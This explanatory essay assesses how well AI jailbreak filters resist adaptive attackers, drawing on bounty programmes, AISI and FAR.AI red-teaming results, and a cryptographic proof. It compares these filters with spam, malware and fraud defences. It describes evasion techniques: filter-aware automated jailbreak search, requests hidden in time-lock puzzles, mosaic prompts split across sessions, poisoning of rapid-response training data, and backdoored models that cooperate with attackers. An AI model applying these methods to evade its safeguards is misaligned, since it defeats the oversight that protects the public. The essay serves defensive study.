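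OpenAI has used a similar two-stage arrangement, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the company's 2025 documents on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Recognising a topic is easier than detecting jailbreaks and harm, which Anthropic's first stage was designed to do. However, it sends the second classifier many harmless conversations, such as homework questions, and it doesn't help if an attacker disguises the topic.

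The two companies' designs may be converging. In June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's cybersecurity probe escalated "suspicious" traffic. In September, it wrote that Fable 5.1's probe escalated traffic related to cybersecurity. The change may be only in the wording, or the probe may have become more of a topic filter.

Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but its filter blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the type of code in effect serves as a clue to who is asking. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, and the filter blocks them too.

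Hacking also shows why a filter has to keep checking after the first request. In ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. This happened after 27 turns on average, so the opening request alone can't have triggered them every time. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity filters mostly on such long tasks because it considers them the most likely route to widespread abuse.

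## How filters hold up when attackers adapt

The easiest way to test a filter is to run published jailbreaks against it and measure the share that get through. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, looked at 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 relied on this success rate alone. It argues that the rate doesn't capture how real attackers adapt.

A filter that stops 99 of 100 known jailbreaks scores 99%. But an attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works and can then use it every time, so the filter doesn't protect against that attacker. If the developer blocks that jailbreak too, the score rises to 100% and the attacker starts altering the other 99. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences, many of a kind that other studies test on old lists of attacks.

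### Ten published jailbreaks and six filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran both kinds of test. They first tried ten published jailbreak methods on seven AI models and checked whether six filters would have caught them. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. Many of the high success rates in earlier papers came from attacks on models with no filter, so those papers probably overstated the danger to real services.

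"At least one filter" is a generous standard, because one of the six, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless request in a separate test and so would catch almost any jailbreak. The most convincing results came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter. It let through no more than 9% of the prompts from any method, but it flagged 14% of harmless requests. LlamaGuard, a model trained as a filter, flagged 6% of harmless requests but let through 48% of the prompts from the method it handled worst. The harmless requests were on sensitive topics, so all these filters should flag a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

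The researchers then adapted one attack to the filter. In this attack, one AI model rewrites a request until another rates it as successful. The standard version did not check against the filter while searching, and succeeded 28.4% of the time with OpenAI's moderation filter in place. When the attack also checked whether each answer would pass the filter, it succeeded 88.3% of the time. With no filter, the success rate was 97.6%.

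Xin and colleagues conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort a jailbreak takes, even for an attacker who adapts. In this test the extra effort was small, since the average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4 and a program did all the work. OpenAI's moderation filter is a general tool for spotting harmful content, and here it protected a small open-weight model, so the result is weak evidence about filters that a developer has built to resist determined attackers.

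### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

Developers test stronger filters by paying people to break them. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

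Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When Anthropic required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six. However, the early version of the filter was far too strict for everyday use and refused many more harmless requests than later versions. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter could withstand many motivated people, but left open whether a practical one could.

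Cunningham and colleagues addressed that in January 2026 by comparing four designs with much lower refusal rates. This time they used eight questions, and they counted a method as a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of them with half the detail of an unprotected model's. The table shows how many attack queries it took to find each serious weakness.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attack queries | Queries per weakness | 95% range |
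|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 31,000–100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 31,000–930,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 49,000–350,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 36,000–7.8 million |

The last column gives the range of true rates that would fit each count reasonably well, based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The ranges are wide because the counts are tiny. If testers had found one more weakness in the exchange classifier, its figure would have dropped from 113,000 queries to 75,000, and one fewer would have doubled it to 226,000.

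The exchange classifier looks about twice as strong as the separate classifiers. But if the two were equally strong, luck would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, or one in 124,000. Luck would produce that gap only about one time in 22. So the newer designs are probably stronger as a group, but there isn't enough data to rank them against each other.

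The queries differed in ways these calculations don't account for. The researchers used different questions and payments for the cascade, and the oldest design guarded a different model from the next two. Testers also sent queries at a very different rate from someone typing into a chat window. In the final round they made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds.

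Search time is easier to interpret. Testers found four methods that got all eight answers past the separate classifiers, and reported that these took 27 hours on average to find. They found only one for the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight answers past the cascade in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. The cascade had passed a bounty before these more skilled attackers broke it. This matters for the final system too, because its good result also came from a bounty. Testers found no universal jailbreak in those 1,736 hours, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find.

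### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has attacked the safeguards of several companies. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer harmful biology questions reliably, and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The pessimistic reading of the CAPTCHA record predicts the opposite, that universal jailbreaks should take less effort to find with each generation of filters.

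Some of that increase arises because the 10 minutes for the first system excludes the time spent inventing the jailbreak, which was already public. For the second system, the expert had to invent a new one. Even so, a defence that forces attackers to invent a jailbreak is better than one they can break with a jailbreak they find online, particularly against beginners, who AISI expects would need far longer than its experts.

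AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Progress was uneven, as some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, and safeguards were much weaker outside biology. The leader of AISI's red team said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics.

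In a public attack competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences. The 40-fold improvement is therefore what one company achieved in one heavily defended field, and other companies won't match it just by releasing a more capable model.

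AISI's newer results don't continue the rise. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 its team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. The biology test took slightly longer, at seven hours, but it covered a different field and perhaps a different company's model, so the comparison doesn't show that safeguards got worse.

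Counting expert hours also leaves out the work that attackers automate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same team using a program to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed system until it gave a dangerous answer. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a tool like that becomes common, an attack could take less human time even while needing more queries.

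### What the 2026 tests add

A July 2026 test by the research group FAR.AI gives a more favourable picture of the best safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the group broke known jailbreaks into parts and used software to recombine them. The group counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

No combination worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the group estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost more than $14,000. Hundreds of combinations worked against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $58 was enough to find one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested. Some of the parts came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

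According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI tried roughly 1,500 combinations but deliberately left out attacks that learn from each refusal, so the test was closer to running a fixed list than to an adaptive attack. For some models, human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The low scores are therefore more informative than the high ones. A model that scores low lacks protection against attacks its competitors already stop, but an expert might still jailbreak one that scores high, as happened with every system AISI had tested by the end of 2025.

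OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes separate tests for fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed test uses a set of difficult prompts written by AI models acting as attackers. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which helps to show whether Astra had learned more than to recognise one attacker's style.

In the adaptive test, the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. OpenAI allows it *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A near-perfect refusal rate on single attempts can therefore be poor protection against a persistent attacker.

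Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests. OpenAI reports that in a related set of cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warns that it wrote its fixed prompts to get past earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly on them. If it chose the cybersecurity prompts in the same way, the gap exaggerates the improvement. The system card's jailbreak tests also leave out the classifiers that protect the live service, so they measure Astra's training rather than its filters.

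### Jailbreaks that damage the answer

A program that passes a CAPTCHA gets the same account as anyone else, but a jailbreak may get its user a worse answer than the model would normally give, because the model has to process the disguise as well as answer the question.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The model scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another. Each question has four choices, so guessing would score 25%. The first jailbreak therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

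A long chain of answers that are often wrong could be worse than useless to someone planning an attack, especially if they lack the training to spot the mistakes. This is why the bounty programmes scored how detailed the answers were rather than just counting refusals.

The two jailbreaks probably differ because one gives the model more extra work than the other. A heavy disguise leaves the model less capacity to reason about the science, while a light one is easier for the model to handle but may also be easier for a filter to recognise. Xin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off, in which some attacks that were better at avoiding filters were worse at getting harmful answers.

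Attackers can sometimes avoid this trade-off. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues also expect attackers to find methods that reduce capability less. The loss may shrink as models improve, because a better model might easily understand a disguise that confuses today's. Developers benefit from capability loss when it happens, but relying on it would be risky.

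### How fast a filter can recover

When somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer has to notice it, reproduce it, change the filter and check that the change works. The time this takes matters as much as the time needed to find the jailbreak. Suppose an attacker begins a new search as soon as the developer fixes the last weakness. If each search takes *S* days and each repair takes *R* days, the attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

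*R* / (*S* + *R*)

If an attacker needs seven hours, or about one working day, to find a jailbreak and the repair takes a week, the attacker has a working jailbreak seven days out of eight. A one-day repair cuts that to half the time. If the search takes 100 hours, or about 12 working days, and the repair takes one day, the share falls to about 8%. The formula is useful for assessing attackers who need access for months, such as criminals running scams. A low share is less reassuring when an attacker can get everything they need in an afternoon, because the first working jailbreak is enough.

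*Rapid Response* (2024) is the best-known research on fast repair. In this approach, the developer watches for jailbreaks that succeed and uses a few examples to update the defence, rather than trying to stop every jailbreak in advance. Software can turn those examples into many variations for training, so that the classifier learns the general method and not just the exact wording. The study tested repairs on jailbreak methods the developer had seen and on unseen variants, because an attacker's obvious next step is to alter the old method slightly.

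This approach assumes that the developer can later identify jailbreaks it failed to stop, which isn't easy in ordinary traffic. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) searched a collection of unfiltered chatbot conversations by generating an answer to each prompt and using a moderation tool to flag toxic answers. The researchers then read the 1,200 flagged prompts by hand and found 54 jailbreaks. This search would have missed any jailbreak whose answer looked harmless to the tool.

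The same study found that a classifier that never changes eventually stops working because jailbreaks change. But they changed fairly slowly, and universal jailbreaks developed gradually from earlier ones. A developer that regularly retrains its filter on recent examples could probably keep up with most of the jailbreaks that circulate in public. That doesn't extend to jailbreaks that an expert invents and keeps secret.

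OpenAI treats repairing its safeguards as ongoing work. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. For Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Rerunning a fixed list can show whether an update has reopened an old gap. OpenAI has also had AISI test its biological safeguards on an ongoing basis since 2025, not only before launches.

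There is less evidence on how well specific fixes hold up. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's June fix for the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported worked against that method but also caused more false positives. Neither case shows how long the same attackers would need to get past the repaired safeguards.

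Fast repair can also introduce a weakness. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed that attackers can corrupt the examples used to retrain a filter, so that it blocks harmless requests or misses later jailbreaks. They note that Anthropic is among the companies using rapid response in live services. A person could check new training examples before each update, but that would slow the repair.

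### Whether better AI helps attack or repair

With CAPTCHAs, automatic learning mainly helped the attacker. Salman and Bicakci's solver recovered much of its accuracy by retraining on the pictures meant to defeat it. Filters reverse the roles, because the developer retrains on whatever the attacker sends. CAPTCHA designers also had to keep puzzles easy for people, and attackers similarly have to keep a jailbreak clear enough for the model to give a useful answer.

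Developers can now do much of this searching before anyone else has access to the model. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. To match this, an outside attacker would have to send a similar number of requests through accounts that OpenAI can close. A developer that finds a weakness first can also fix the service for everyone at once.

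The search produced a stronger filter. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but that they also interfere with legitimate users. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to tell harmful activity from legitimate use.

Better AI also lets attackers automate their search for weaknesses, and one success may be enough for them, while the developer has to find and fix many weaknesses. A growing capability gap between the model and its filter would also help attackers. AISI points out that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. Anthropic's probes may narrow this gap, because they use the guarded model's own activations.

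Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked for a decade on making AI systems resist attack, was until recently rather pessimistic about defence. The Cognitive Revolution presents him as less pessimistic now, and the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lend the change some support. So far, better AI seems to have helped developers more than attackers where developers spent heavily on a narrow set of harms. It has helped users of the other two models much less, although the developers of those models could have copied existing defences.

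This advantage depends on the developer's automated attacker finding the same weaknesses that outsiders would. OpenAI checked this by testing Astra against attackers quite different from those in its training, and still saw an improvement. A harder check would be to let independent experts attack the finished service for several weeks with their own automated tools, and to repeat this after each repair. If each new jailbreak took longer to find than the last, that would be good evidence against the pessimistic prediction.

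## Why recognising harmful requests is harder than setting puzzles

Motoyama and colleagues argued in 2010 that computer security usually favours the attacker, because in most contests the attacker produces something new and the defender has to recognise it, which is almost always much harder. A spammer can reword an advertisement in a minute, while the mail provider has to catch every possible rewording without blocking real mail. Motoyama and colleagues were not writing about AI, but their argument implies that input filters should do worse than CAPTCHAs.

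With a CAPTCHA, the website produces a new puzzle and the attacker's software has to recognise what is in it. For this reason, a careful website was judged to have "largely won the war" against software. An input filter reverses these roles, because the attacker writes the request and the developer has to recognise whether it is harmful.

They supported the argument with a rough calculation. Suppose a solver for a new CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to write, and workers solve the same CAPTCHA for $0.50 per thousand. The solver has to produce 20 million correct answers to recover its cost. If it is right 30% of the time, that takes more than 65 million attempts. A website could change its puzzle long before then, and some well-run sites already had a replacement ready.

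### Cheap recognition helps filters too

The calculation depends on how much recognition costs. Motoyama and colleagues said that a technological breakthrough could reverse their conclusion, and vision-language models have largely reversed it. An attacker who uses a general model doesn't have to recover $10,000 for each new puzzle. CAPTCHAs lost ground to software even though websites had the easier task of setting the puzzles.

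The same progress helps input filters, because the best ones are built on language models that can already follow a request in another language or an unusual wording. In 2010, when software could barely read distorted letters, the argument would have been a strong one against any filter that had to understand ordinary language. It is much weaker now that recognition is easy for software, which helps attackers solve CAPTCHAs but also helps defenders filter requests.

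The developer of a filter has two disadvantages that a CAPTCHA designer doesn't. A CAPTCHA has a known answer, but a filter has to estimate what a stranger will do with the reply. A CAPTCHA designer can also choose the kind of puzzle that software is worst at, whereas an attacker chooses what to send a filter and can pick the kind of request it handles worst.

The attacker's choice is limited too, because the disguise must hide the request's meaning from the filter but leave it clear enough for the model to give a useful answer.

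### A proof about weaker filters

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models there are always harmful requests that a much weaker filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), explains the assumption that the filter is weaker. If a filter were as powerful as the model, the developer could use it in place of the model, but would then need to make the filter itself safe.

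The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until they have done a set amount of computing. In their version, the solver takes a number *r*, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number *n*, and repeats this *t* times:

r → r² → r⁴ → … → r^(2^t)

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work. The person who set the puzzle has a shortcut. They made *n* by multiplying two primes, *p* and *q*, so they can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

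If *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, then *n* = 77 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the setter only needs to calculate 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else reaches 16 by squaring ten times modulo 77. In a real puzzle *n* has hundreds of digits, and the proof assumes that nobody can find a shortcut without knowing *p* and *q*.

Ball and colleagues imagine an innocent-looking request whose wording hides a time-lock puzzle with a harmful request locked inside. People can phrase the same question in many ways, so some of the wording of an ordinary request is effectively random. The wording of the disguised request looks just as random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The model has time to solve it, but the filter doesn't. If the filter could tell the two kinds of request apart anyway, the puzzle wouldn't be as hard as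 assumed. The filter therefore has to let the harmful request through or block innocent ones that look the same.

The result holds only if the model has substantially more computing power than the filter and the filter has no access to the model's internals. Innocent requests must also vary widely, because a puzzle would stand out if everyone typed the same few sentences. The 2025 version adds cases in which the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker uses. In those cases, even a filter with far more computing power fails, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker, as it might if someone had built a back door into it.

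Ball and colleagues also prove that output filters can fail, even with more computing power than the model, when it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. Someone might have to carry out the plan to discover the harm.

### What the proof means for real models

The theorem is that some models can't be protected in this way. Ball and colleagues construct one by adding a special mode in which it finds the hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction inside. They conceded in 2025 that this behaviour may be "contrived". The proof doesn't show that Claude or GPT has such a mode, and it gives no estimate of how often a real filter would fail.

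They reply that a filter imposed by an outsider who can't inspect the model has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it fails. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters alone, but it applies less to a company that trains both the model and its filter. They also point out that weaknesses that look artificial in theory sometimes matter in practice. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money) on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had seemed like an edge case.

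The theorem concerns some models and the worst possible requests. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates it by applying it to any system that uses less computing for safety than for the model. Ball and colleagues found some evidence of a milder gap in practice. In their small experiments, requests that took extra work to read got past two lightweight filters more often.

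Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit by giving filters more and more computing power. Harmful answers became rarer, then levelled off above zero. But the researchers identified harmful answers mainly by keywords, which can flag a harmless answer that contains an alarming word, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been harmless.

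Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing as the model. Anthropic's probes come close to meeting both conditions with very little extra computing, because they reuse the model's activations. If a model unlocks a hidden request and acts on it, the unlocked request should leave some trace in those activations, so the theorem doesn't cover probes.

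That doesn't prove that probes work. A probe is a simple weighted sum and could miss a harmful idea that the model represents in an unfamiliar way. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) make the related point in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a detector's past successes don't guarantee that it will catch kinds of deception nobody anticipated. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the final score also depends on a classifier that reads only the text, so a request that fools that classifier can still lower the score. A probe also has to wait for the model to process the request, so a filter that decides before the model has read anything can't use one.

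Amer and colleagues prove a broader limit that doesn't depend on computing speed. For a model that could produce any text, a filter that never makes a mistake exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run doesn't, because no algorithm can decide that for every program. Any filter that blocks all the harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

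The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but a developer could still have a filter that makes very few mistakes. Most of the infinitely many programs that a filter misjudges may be ones that nobody will ever write, and Amer and colleagues stress that their result puts no lower limit on a filter's average error. Real answers also have a maximum length, which makes a perfect filter possible in principle, although there is no general method for building one.

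### Harm that is not in the text

More computing power can't help a filter when the text doesn't contain the information it needs. Suppose a company runs a treasure hunt, offers a prize to the first person to name a hidden city, and asks an AI developer to block requests for help with it. On three different days, a player asks which European capitals are furthest west, which of those have trams, and which European city had a major earthquake in 1755. Together the answers identify the city as Lisbon, but tourists and students ask the same questions.

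A pharmacologist and a poisoner may ask about snake venom in the same words. A filter that reads only the request must give both the same score, however powerful it is, so it has to block both or let both through. CAPTCHAs avoid this problem because they don't depend on why a visitor wants to enter the site.

The combination of questions identifies players more reliably than any single question. Suppose that 100,000 people use the model, that 100 of them are players who ask all three questions, and that everyone else has a 1% chance of asking each one. About 1,000 other people will ask about the earthquake, so only one in eleven of those who ask is a player. The chance that someone else asks all three is one in a million, so almost everybody who does is a player. This example overstates how well the filter would work, because a person's questions tend to be related. Somebody planning a holiday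 in Lisbon might ask all three.

A filter can take the combination of questions into account only if it sees them together. An exchange classifier can do so if the questions come in one conversation. But the player can start a new conversation each time, use several accounts, or look up one of the answers elsewhere. Even a filter that judged each answer perfectly could then miss the harm, so developers also need some monitoring across conversations. Glukhov and colleagues (2024, discussed by Ball and colleagues) call harmful requests split up in this way "mosaic prompts". Amer and colleagues leave them out of their analysis.

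When an AI agent operates a computer, developers can sometimes avoid judging text at all. A monitor can check each action just before it happens and stop forbidden ones, such as deleting a backup. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce such a rule perfectly if somebody has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor can detect and stop every one. This helps against an agent that might do damage itself, but not when a user gets information from the AI and does the damage elsewhere.

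### Spam, malware and card fraud

Motoyama and colleagues gave spam and malware as examples of contests that favour the attacker, but sixteen years later defenders are doing fairly well against both.

*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested 11 email filters for 16 days in May 2026 on 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones. Eight filters caught about 99.9% or more of the spam and blocked no legitimate email. The best missed about 12 spam emails. These results make the industry look somewhat better than it is, because half of the products tested kept their results private. The sample of legitimate email was also small, so a filter that blocked none of it could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.25%.

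These scores don't mean that spam is easy to recognise. Rspamd, a free open-source filter, caught only 68% of the spam in the same test and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate email, while its premium version caught 93% of the spam. Good results seem to depend on constant work by the company that runs the filter.

The best spam filters have kept up for a long time. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) found that Bitdefender's filter caught 99.99% of spam with no false positives, and another Bitdefender product caught 99.98% ten years later. However, Virus Bulletin (2012) reported that catch rates had fallen earlier that year before recovering.

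Attackers have adapted by putting less of the harm in the email. Two phishing messages in the 2026 test came from real senders, and the most dangerous part of each attack was outside the email. One was a genuine notification from Jira, which companies use to handle support requests, with the attacker's text in the body. The other came from a business account that had probably been hijacked, and carried a Word document that linked to a malicious page.

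Malware detection has a theoretical limit much like the one Amer and colleagues prove for AI filters. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus. Antivirus software has been useful anyway. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products and checked whether each online threat changed the test computer. According to a forum discussion of the results, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of 400 threats with no false positives, while a product from ESET blocked 98.5% with two. AV-Comparatives cautions in its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) that even a perfect score covers only the widespread malware used in the test. It is weak evidence of how well a product would block a program written for a single victim.

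Banks stop a much smaller share of card fraud. The table uses figures from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which covers cards issued in the UK.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted card fraud stopped, by value | 61% | 69% |
| Loss per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |
| Cases with a loss | 1.82 million | 3.78 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |

Banks lost less to fraud per pound spent even though the number of cases doubled, because criminals moved to smaller frauds. Scoring each payment for risk explains only part of the fall. Chips also made cards harder to copy, and one-time passcodes made stolen card details harder to use, though criminals now trick customers into sharing the passcodes.

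Criminals have also had more success with payments that customers make themselves. Losses from this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. In an investment scam, the customer, the account and the payment are all genuine, so the bank has little to recognise as fraud. UK Finance says these scams often start with small payments, which makes later, larger ones look less unusual. Banks face the same problem as a filter that receives the treasure hunter's questions, because each step looks normal and the harm is in the purpose.

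### Why these filters can afford to miss some attacks

Users help email filters a great deal by reporting the spam that gets through and moving good messages out of the spam folder. 9to5Google (2024) reports that one of Gmail's AI models reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before and helps block 20% more spam. Banks hear from customers who find payments they didn't make.

An AI developer gets only half of this feedback, because someone whose harmless request is blocked may complain, but someone who gets help with a weapon won't. If developers listened only to complaints, they would keep loosening their filters. They have to pay people to find the harmful requests their filters miss, and Anthropic's bounty programmes showed that these reports are expensive.

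Email filters also see an enormous number of attacks. According to a Google security white paper, 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Attackers constantly produce new cases, as Motoyama and colleagues described, but Gmail scans more than 300 billion attachments a week and can learn from what it finds. AI developers have very few real attempts at a biological attack to learn from, so they train their filters largely on examples written by other AI models.

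This shortage is less serious than it looks, because a filter can learn to recognise disguises separately from the subjects they hide. Many people try jailbreaks out of curiosity or for minor misuse, and the same disguises could hide a request about weapons. A developer can collect many of these attempts, but not the methods that experts keep private.

The biggest difference is how much harm a miss can do. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. On those figures, up to 14 million unwanted emails could still get through each day, but most would waste only a few seconds of somebody's time.

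Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose that a share α of all uses comes from attackers, that each attacker gets something forbidden past the filter with probability σ, and that the resulting loss is at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

Some invented numbers show how much λ matters. If half of all email is spam, one spam email in a thousand gets through, and each costs its reader one cent, the expected loss is $0.000005 per email. Now suppose that one request in a billion to an AI model comes from someone planning a mass attack, that the filter again misses one in a thousand of these, and that each miss causes $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is ten cents per request, or 20,000 times as much. The formula doesn't include the filter's accuracy on everyone else's requests, so a low average error rate doesn't mean the expected loss is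 low.

Email providers and banks can also undo some of their mistakes. Microsoft (2026) calls the removal of harmful email after delivery "an increasingly critical backstop" for its filter, and UK banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. An AI developer can close an account, but it can't take back an answer the user has already read.

Getting a dangerous answer is not the same as carrying out an attack, and someone with a long project will probably need many such answers. If a filter had an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each harmful request, it would have an 88% chance of raising at least one alarm over 20 requests. The developer can therefore tolerate some misses, provided that somebody acts on the alarm. A universal jailbreak removes much of this protection because the chances of catching each request are no longer independent.

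Filters against hacking resemble spam and fraud filters more than filters against biological weapons do. Hacking attempts are common, victims often discover them, and software companies can then fix the flaw. The record of spam and fraud filters is therefore fairly good evidence that a filter can limit everyday hacking for years, even if it misses some. It is much weaker evidence about biological attacks, because developers have few real cases to learn from and a single miss could be disastrous.

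## Judging accounts and identities in AI services

When the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a developer can still look at the account that sent it, including its history, payment method, network address and sometimes a verified name. AI developers now use all of these, mostly alongside their filters or after the fact. In cybersecurity and biology, they have also begun to decide in advance which users may make which requests.

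### Watching an account over time

A request filter checks at most one conversation, while a long project can run through hundreds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. The group's AI agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions for use in later sessions. The group searched security products for flaws, as defenders also do, so a single session might have looked like ordinary research. A record linking those sessions to attempts on foreign government networks is much harder to explain innocently.

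Biology has the same problem. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that sophisticated actors rely on the field's many legitimate uses to keep "plausible deniability" about their research. A long series of questions can make that denial less plausible if the questions fit a weapons project better than the user's stated work.

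False alarms also accumulate in long account histories. Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged about one exchange in 2,000. If those flags fell at random, someone with 2,000 exchanges a year would have a 63% chance of at least one. They probably cluster among people such as toxicologists, who could get dozens. A developer can't treat a few flags as proof of bad intent, so somebody has to look at what the person was doing.

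### Linking accounts that work together

Some misuse cannot be seen even in the full history of one account. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, can be one example. Companies routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also use the technique to copy abilities that took years to develop. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

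The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The requests looked ordinary too. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts |
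|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Technical data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Technical data, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

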